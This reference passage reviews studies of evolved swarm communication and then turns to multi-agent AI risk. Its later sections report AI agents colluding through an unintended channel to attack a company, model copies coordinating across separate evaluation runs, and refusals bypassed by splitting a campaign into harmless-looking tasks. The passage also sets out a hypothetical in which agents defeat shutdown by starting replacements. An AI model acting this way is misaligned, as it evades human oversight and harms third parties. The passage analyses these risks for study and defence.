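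Explicit signaling is therefore not necessary for swarming in general, if swarming includes aggregation. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with agents that group by sight. Both studies are consistent with the 2016 result, because the 2016 agents could not see one another and needed signals to locate others. Sight gives the same information without any help from the agent that is seen. This also removes the freerider problem, because an agent can't easily avoid being seen the way it can stop signaling.

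### Chemical trails in ant colonies

Even if agents can gather without signals, communication may still make them better foragers. *Emergent communication enhances foraging behavior in evolved swarms* (Jimenez Romero, Yegenoglu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with simulated ant colonies that had to find food and bring it back to the nest quickly. Each ant was controlled by a spiking neural network, whose units send each other brief pulses, as biological neurons do. The ants could leave pheromone, a chemical that other ants can detect, but the researchers wrote no rule for when to use it.

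Ants evolved to leave pheromone near food and near the nest, which guided others between the two. Colonies that evolved this behaviour foraged better than colonies that didn't. But the colonies that didn't may also have failed in other ways, such as steering badly, so blocking pheromone in a random half of the colonies from the start would give a fairer estimate of its value.

The ants' pheromone also has a clearer link to food than the signals in the 2016 simulation. An ant leaves it close to a food pile, and the trail stays there after the ant has gone. Selection also acted on the whole colony's performance, so an ant that saved effort by leaving no trail could not outcompete its nestmates.

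### Better individuals, worse groups

*Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization* (Takata, Maruyama and colleagues, including Ikegami, 2024) examines how a group performs when selection ignores the group entirely. The researchers evolved single agents to follow chemical gradients. Each agent was alone in a square field with five patches of pheromone, and selection favored agents that collected the most. Every ten generations, the researchers put 1,024 copies of the best agent in an empty field, where each left its own trail. They measured the group's performance by the average amount of pheromone its members collected.

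In the run they describe in most detail, the copies moved in straight lines at first. By generation 100, they formed patterns resembling ant trails, with some agents staying in one area and others roaming widely, even though all had identical controllers. By generation 500, most sat still in dense clusters and group performance peaked. After generation 1,000, the clusters grew slightly larger and kept moving, and their members collected less. An agent on its own performed about as well as before.

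In the researchers' ten runs, group performance varied widely once individual performance was high, so one could not predict it from how well a single agent did. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that too much individual optimization "almost always" makes groups less effective.

Their explanation for the decline, weaker coupling between the agents' sensors and movements, also has a problem. Takata, Tang and colleagues repeat this explanation in the 2026 journal version, *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents*. The 2024 preprint measures the coupling by mutual information, or how much the sensor readings reveal about the movements. The coupling was lowest at generation 500, when the group performed best. Across the ten runs, its correlation with group performance averaged −0.41, so weaker coupling tended to go with better performance.

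A more likely explanation, though untested, is that selection did not maintain group performance. The agents evolved in a field where pheromone patches stayed in place and faded, but in the test the pheromone came from 1,024 moving agents. Two controllers could perform equally well during evolution and very differently in the test, and selection would not favor the one that worked better in a group. Random changes could then improve or worsen group performance without affecting individual performance.

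### Why the results differ

Most of the apparent disagreements come from differences in what the agents can sense and what selection rewards.

| Study | Available information | What selection favors | Effect of communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | Signals only | Agents that stay near food | Needed for swarming |
| Witkowski and Aubert | Signals on two channels | Agents that gain energy in the game | Unclear |
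| Drozd and colleagues | Signals and a noisy sense of food | Agents that stay near food | Slightly harmful without noise, helpful at high noise |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Sight of food and other agents | Agents that end up with the most food | No signals, but agents gather |
| Jimenez Romero and colleagues | Pheromone, among other cues | Colonies that bring food home quickly | Better foraging |
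| Takata and colleagues | Pheromone | Single agents that collect the most pheromone | Group performance rises, then falls |

Signals help most when agents have no better source of information. The noise study is the best evidence for this, because it changed only the quality of the agents' food sense. Montes-Gonzalez's robots fit the same pattern, since they stopped signaling when they had a compass pointing to food. Similarly, agents that can see their neighbors may not need signals to find them.

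The results on group performance depend more on whether agents evolve together. In the 2016 model, each agent competes among other agents, so it can adapt to their behavior even though selection acts mainly on individuals. The same is true of the foragers that Chaturvedi and colleagues evolved. The agents of Takata and colleagues never met another agent during evolution, so their decline in group performance doesn't show that selection on individuals is generally bad for groups. A direct test would be to evolve the same controllers in a shared field, still rewarding each agent only for what it collects itself, and see whether group performance still falls. If it did, competition between individuals would be a more likely cause than the unfamiliar surroundings.

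## Theory and public views: from swarms to multi-agent AI

### Communication, concurrency and complexity

In 2019, Witkowski and Ikegami argued that groups of communicating agents are a good place to look for open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms. Life on Earth seems to have done this for billions of years, but simulated evolution usually stops producing anything new after a while. The population reaches a solution that every small change makes worse, and selection then holds it there.

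Witkowski and Ikegami start from the adjacent possible, the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for whatever lies one step away from what already exists. Scattered foragers, for example, can't evolve a division of labor within a swarm until they form one. Witkowski and Ikegami think a group explores such steps well because it works on as many objectives as it has members, whereas an ordinary optimizer works on one. They use "objective" loosely, since the agents in the 2016 model behave differently from one another but all gain energy in the same way, by being near food.

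In the theory, communication, concurrency and complexity help a group keep inventing. Communication lets agents combine what they do, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten distinct signals can form 100,000 different messages of five signals each. Human language can nest phrases inside phrases, so the number of possible messages has no upper limit. The 2016 agents each send a single number per step, and nothing suggests that they combine these numbers into longer messages. Witkowski and Ikegami accept that something closer to language may have to evolve before a swarm can innovate indefinitely.

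Concurrency means that the parts of a system change at their own pace, without a shared clock. Keeping every part of a very large system in step is impractical, and processes that run at different speeds, such as signaling and evolution, give the system more than one way to learn. But Witkowski and Ikegami note that removing the clock can also destroy complex behavior in cellular automata, which are grid models such as the Game of Life. In the Game of Life, a row of three live cells flips between horizontal and vertical forever, as long as all cells update at once. If an end cell updates first, it dies because it has only one live neighbor, and the other two then die as well.

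Their own model is only partly concurrent, because agents can be born or die at any time but all move once per time step. None of the studies compares this arrangement with ordinary generations, so they provide no evidence that concurrency helped.

Complexity covers both the size of the group and the richness of its surroundings. The main evidence comes from large boids runs, in which flocks of more than a few thousand boids behaved differently from smaller ones. Witkowski and Ikegami expect a further change each time the population grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The largest run had only 256 times as many boids as the smallest, so the runs can't show whether such changes recur.

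### Limited channels as filters

Witkowski and Ikegami connect the three factors through the idea of a bottleneck, a narrow point that lets only some information through. They compare it to the information bottleneck, a method from information theory for compressing data while keeping what matters. Suppose that X is everything a sender observes, T is its signal, and Y is what the listener needs to know. The method looks for the signal that minimizes

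I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets how much relevance counts compared with brevity.

For example, a forager observes whether food is on the left or right and whether the light is bright or dim. The two facts are unrelated, and both outcomes of each are equally likely, so each fact carries 1 bit. The listener needs only the food's location. With β at 2, a signal about food scores 1 − 2 = −1, a signal about light scores 1 − 0 = 1, and a signal about both scores 2 − 2 = 0. The lowest score is best, so the method picks the signal about food.

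A narrow channel doesn't guarantee a useful signal, because one bit could just as well describe the light. Something else has to favor the useful signal, and in a simulation natural selection could do this. But the 2016 agents can't sense food, so they have no direct information about it to pass on.

Witkowski and Ikegami find three bottlenecks in the foraging model: selection, which removes unsuccessful agents; the neural controller, which reduces many sensor readings to a few outputs; and the signal. In the same paper, they also use "bottleneck" for a hurdle that evolution must clear before going further, and for the limits of their computers. Both may well shape what evolves, but neither filters information in the sense of the formula.

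They do not measure how much useful information passes through any of these bottlenecks, so the comparison remains an analogy. One could test it by limiting agents to two, four or sixteen signal strengths in different runs and counting the new behaviors that evolve. If filtering promotes invention, some limited channel should lead to more new behaviors than an unlimited one.

### How open-ended are the swarms?

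Witkowski and Ikegami say that they have not proved their swarms are open-ended, and that no artificial system has yet achieved open-endedness. They suggest that proof might require communication that keeps growing more complex, or an unbroken series of innovations. Their models don't come close to either, because each produces one main innovation, such as swarming or clusters of cooperators, and then keeps it or cycles between gaining and losing it.

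They do cite the variety of genotypes late in a run, which they interpret as many distinct behaviors. But if selection has relaxed, as they also argue, many of these genotypes may produce nearly the same behavior. Counting behaviors directly would be more convincing.

The paper ends with the broader inference that open-ended systems are more likely to come from "large collectives of communicating agents" than from centralized computation. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but none of the three studies includes a centralized system for comparison. A fair test would give one large controller and a swarm the same amount of computation and measure which keeps producing novelty for longer. The noise study also showed that communication isn't always an advantage, even in foraging.

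### What Witkowski has said about AI

Witkowski's public comments on AI mostly concern what intelligence is and how people should treat artificial beings. In his 2023 interview with Lux Capital, he described the goal of AI as modeling human intelligence, and artificial life as the broader study of diverse intelligences. He complained that even the best algorithms eventually reach their objective and stop creating anything new. He also thought technologies able to replicate much of what humans do were further off than some people claimed.

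*Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023), which Witkowski co-wrote, argues that technology should be a partner to humans rather than a mere tool. "Autopoietic" means self-producing, as a living cell is. The paper builds on definitions from *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022): stress is the gap between how things are and how they should be for an agent, care is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is the ability to find and pursue such relief. These definitions apply to cells, people and machines. An agent's intelligence grows as it comes to care about more, including the stress of others, which it can learn about through signals. The definitions fit the 2016 agents poorly, because those agents sense others' signals but not their own energy level. The framework describes how a capable agent might come to care about others, but it gives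 no reason to expect that any particular AI system will.

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, ask what humans might owe to artificial life. They argue that creators may have special obligations to their creations, like those of a parent to a child, and recommend that developers avoid building AI systems whose moral status would be unclear. They also raise the possibility that a group might deserve moral consideration in its own right, and that theories based on individual rights may be hard to apply to systems that can merge and divide. The paper cites the 2016 swarm study as an example of using artificial agents to study morality, but it is a weak example because the experiment was about finding food. The paper's description of AI as "probably still in its infancy" reflects the systems of 2023 and is now out of date.

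In May 2026 Witkowski became co-founder and chief scientist of Cognisee, a company that aims to build what it calls Artificial Collective Intelligence: networks in which people, AI agents and institutions learn and coordinate. "Scaling models is not the same as understanding intelligence," he said in the announcement by Cognisee (2026). In a second release from Cognisee (2026), issued after a summit he convened that month, he said that the history of intelligence is also "a history of new forms of coordination". He called the company's approach a research agenda and "not a finished answer". These remarks closely match the 2019 theory but add no new evidence for it, and they come from his company's publicity.

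Witkowski does not appear to have commented publicly on the risks of many AI agents interacting. His PhilPeople profile does list "empathic and trustworthy AI" as a research aim, and Better Societies, which runs an accelerator for AI safety projects, includes him among its experts.

### Language-model collectives as artificial life

Other researchers have begun to use the methods of artificial life to study groups of AI agents that run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of human text. *From Text to Life* (2024) examined what artificial life and language-model research could offer each other. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) goes further and treats groups of language-model agents as a material for artificial life that researchers can build, observe and disturb, much as Witkowski and Ikegami disturbed their swarms by muting them.

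According to *Conversable Complexity*, persistence, memory and feedback make such groups lifelike, and might in principle let them produce their own knowledge instead of only carrying out tasks. This resembles the 2019 theory, but with much richer communication. A language-model agent can describe a plan, criticize it and pass on a correction, which an agent cannot do by sending only a number between 0 and 1.

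However, the richer language makes open-endedness harder to judge. Witkowski and Ikegami distinguish novelty that arises within a system from novelty that depends on outside input. They doubt that Picbreeder, a program for evolving pictures, counts as open-ended, because it needs human participants. A group of language-model agents starts with an enormous amount of human input. If the group produces a new idea, researchers have to work out whether it came from the exchange between agents or whether one agent could have produced it alone. Comparing the group with the same number of agents running without contact, using the same amount of computing, would help answer this.

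### Risks from interacting AI agents

AI developers and users increasingly have several agents work together, so group failures have become a practical concern. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) summarizes a study by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which describes three main ways groups can fail. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together, like two delivery robots that each wait for the other to pass. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate when they shouldn't, for example by keeping prices high in a market.

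The study also lists seven risk factors:

- Information asymmetries: agents know different things, which can lead to mistakes, deception or conflict.
- Network effects: a small change in the connections between agents can sharply change how the whole system behaves.
- Selection pressures: competition and repeated training can favor undesirable behavior.
- Destabilizing dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another can create feedback loops.
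- Commitment and trust: agents that can't trust one another miss out on mutual gains, while firm commitments can also serve malicious ends.
- Emergent agency: a group can have goals or abilities that its members lack.
- Multi-agent security: interaction between agents creates new openings for attackers.

In February 2025, the foundation said that most of these dynamics had not yet appeared. Eighteen months later, its research strategist described three real cases in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026). In one, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI coordinated through a channel nobody had intended for that purpose and attacked another company. In another, copies of an Anthropic model coordinated across evaluation runs that were meant to be separate. In the third, a hacking group divided an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless individually,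 so that AI agents would carry them out.

Anderson's main conclusion is that a group may lack the safety properties of its members. One such property is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Suppose ten agents each stop when told to, but each also has instructions to keep the project running, so it starts a replacement whenever another disappears. Nobody can end the project by stopping the agents one at a time, even though each one obeys. The espionage campaign shows the same problem with refusals. An agent may refuse a harmful request when it sees the whole plan, but not when it sees only a small part.

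The OpenAI case is less clear. Some agents justified continuing the attack by noting that their peers were doing it, and some used methods that others had shared. But an agent was unlikely to find the shared messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have reinforced bad behavior more than it caused it. OpenAI had also turned off monitoring for these evaluations and used models with weakened refusals, so the case is weak evidence of how often such behavior would occur in normal use.

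Developers mostly test agents individually, according to Anderson, so they could easily miss problems of this kind. Takata and colleagues' simulations support this concern, because agents that did about equally well alone differed widely as groups.

### When more agents correct errors, and when they don't

Drozd, Witkowski and colleagues proposed that a swarm can filter out its members' errors. Whether a group of AI agents can do this depends on how often its members are right and how closely their errors match. If five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as one agent. If each agent has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five independent agents is right about 32% of the time, which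 is worse than one agent.

Copies of one language model have the same training, so their errors are likely to be more correlated than the independent sensor noise of simulated agents. Anderson expects their misbehavior to be correlated too, and recommends monitoring a group of agents with models from a different family. This would help, though two families trained on much the same text may still miss the same problems.

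Discussion between agents can help, when one points out an error the others missed, or harm, when a confident wrong answer spreads. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied the spread of misaligned ideas between agents and found the risks easy to reduce at present. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organizations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. In tests by Anthropic, coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent ones for the same amount of computation. Anderson thinks coordination would help more in a real attack, where speed matters and one discovery can build on another.

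### Comparing the swarms with AI agents

The agents in the OpenAI case called themselves a swarm, but that doesn't mean they work by the same mechanism as the swarms in Witkowski's research. The comparisons that follow are this reference's own analysis, and Witkowski has not made them.

The freerider takeover in the 2016 model illustrates a problem that also applies to AI agents. A behavior can spread because agents that adopt it do better than the others, even if the group suffers. Suppose an agent's work lowers its own reward by 0.2 units but raises the total reward of its team of ten by 1 unit. If the team divides the reward equally, the agent gets only 0.1 units back and does better by not working. If training instead credits every member with the full team reward, the agent gets 1 unit back and does better by working. Anderson warns that rewarding agents for their apparent contribution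 could also encourage them to free-ride, claim undeserved credit or hide their work from one another.

The biological part of the comparison fails because language-model agents don't starve or leave offspring with small random mutations. Developers choose what to reward and which models to release, so they can correct a bad incentive once they notice it. But removing the incentive to free-ride may create another problem. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to other agents, which makes collusion easier. Simulated ants that evolve for the success of the whole colony have no reason to resist their nestmates, and agents trained only for team success may have little reason to resist their teammates.

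Unplanned communication is a closer match. In both cases, agents came to use a channel in a way that no designer had specified. OpenAI cleared the agents' shared messages without noticing them, and the agents eventually set up the exchange again. Signaling also returned in the 2016 model after freeriders had eliminated it, but that took many generations of mutation and selection. Language-model agents already share a language, so they only need to find somewhere to write. The 2016 agents could not collude in any meaningful sense, because signaling was one of their built-in outputs and they had no instructions to violate and nobody to deceive.

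Methods for studying simulated signals may therefore be more useful here than the theory. Montes-Gonzalez's work with robots showed that switching off a signal can't reveal whether its content matters or only its presence. Similarly, the OpenAI agents might have responded to the methods that others shared or only to the fact that others were taking part. In a safe test environment, researchers could replace the messages with ones that show other agents at work but contain no useful methods. If the misbehavior still spread, removing dangerous information from messages would not be enough to stop it.

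When a group's leaders change, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for what the group does. If influence moves from agent to agent, as Witkowski and Ikegami think it did in their swarm, an investigator who looks only at the last agent to act may miss the one that started the trouble. Measures such as transfer entropy could suggest where to look, but they can also mislead. If two agents react to the same web page and one is slower, the faster one's actions will help predict the slower one's, even if the two never communicate. Anderson similarly distinguishes between misbehavior that spreads from agent to agent and misbehavior that many agents pick up from a shared environment. Cutting off communication would stop only the first kind.

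The comparison fails for blame. The 2016 agents have no owners with goals inside their world, and an agent can't be held responsible for leading a flock for a few hundred steps. People train and deploy AI agents, set their tasks and decide how closely to monitor them. Many systems also have a fixed coordinating agent and keep written records, which can be better evidence of who influenced whom than a statistical measure of movement. In the espionage campaign, the hackers were responsible whichever agent was leading at the time.
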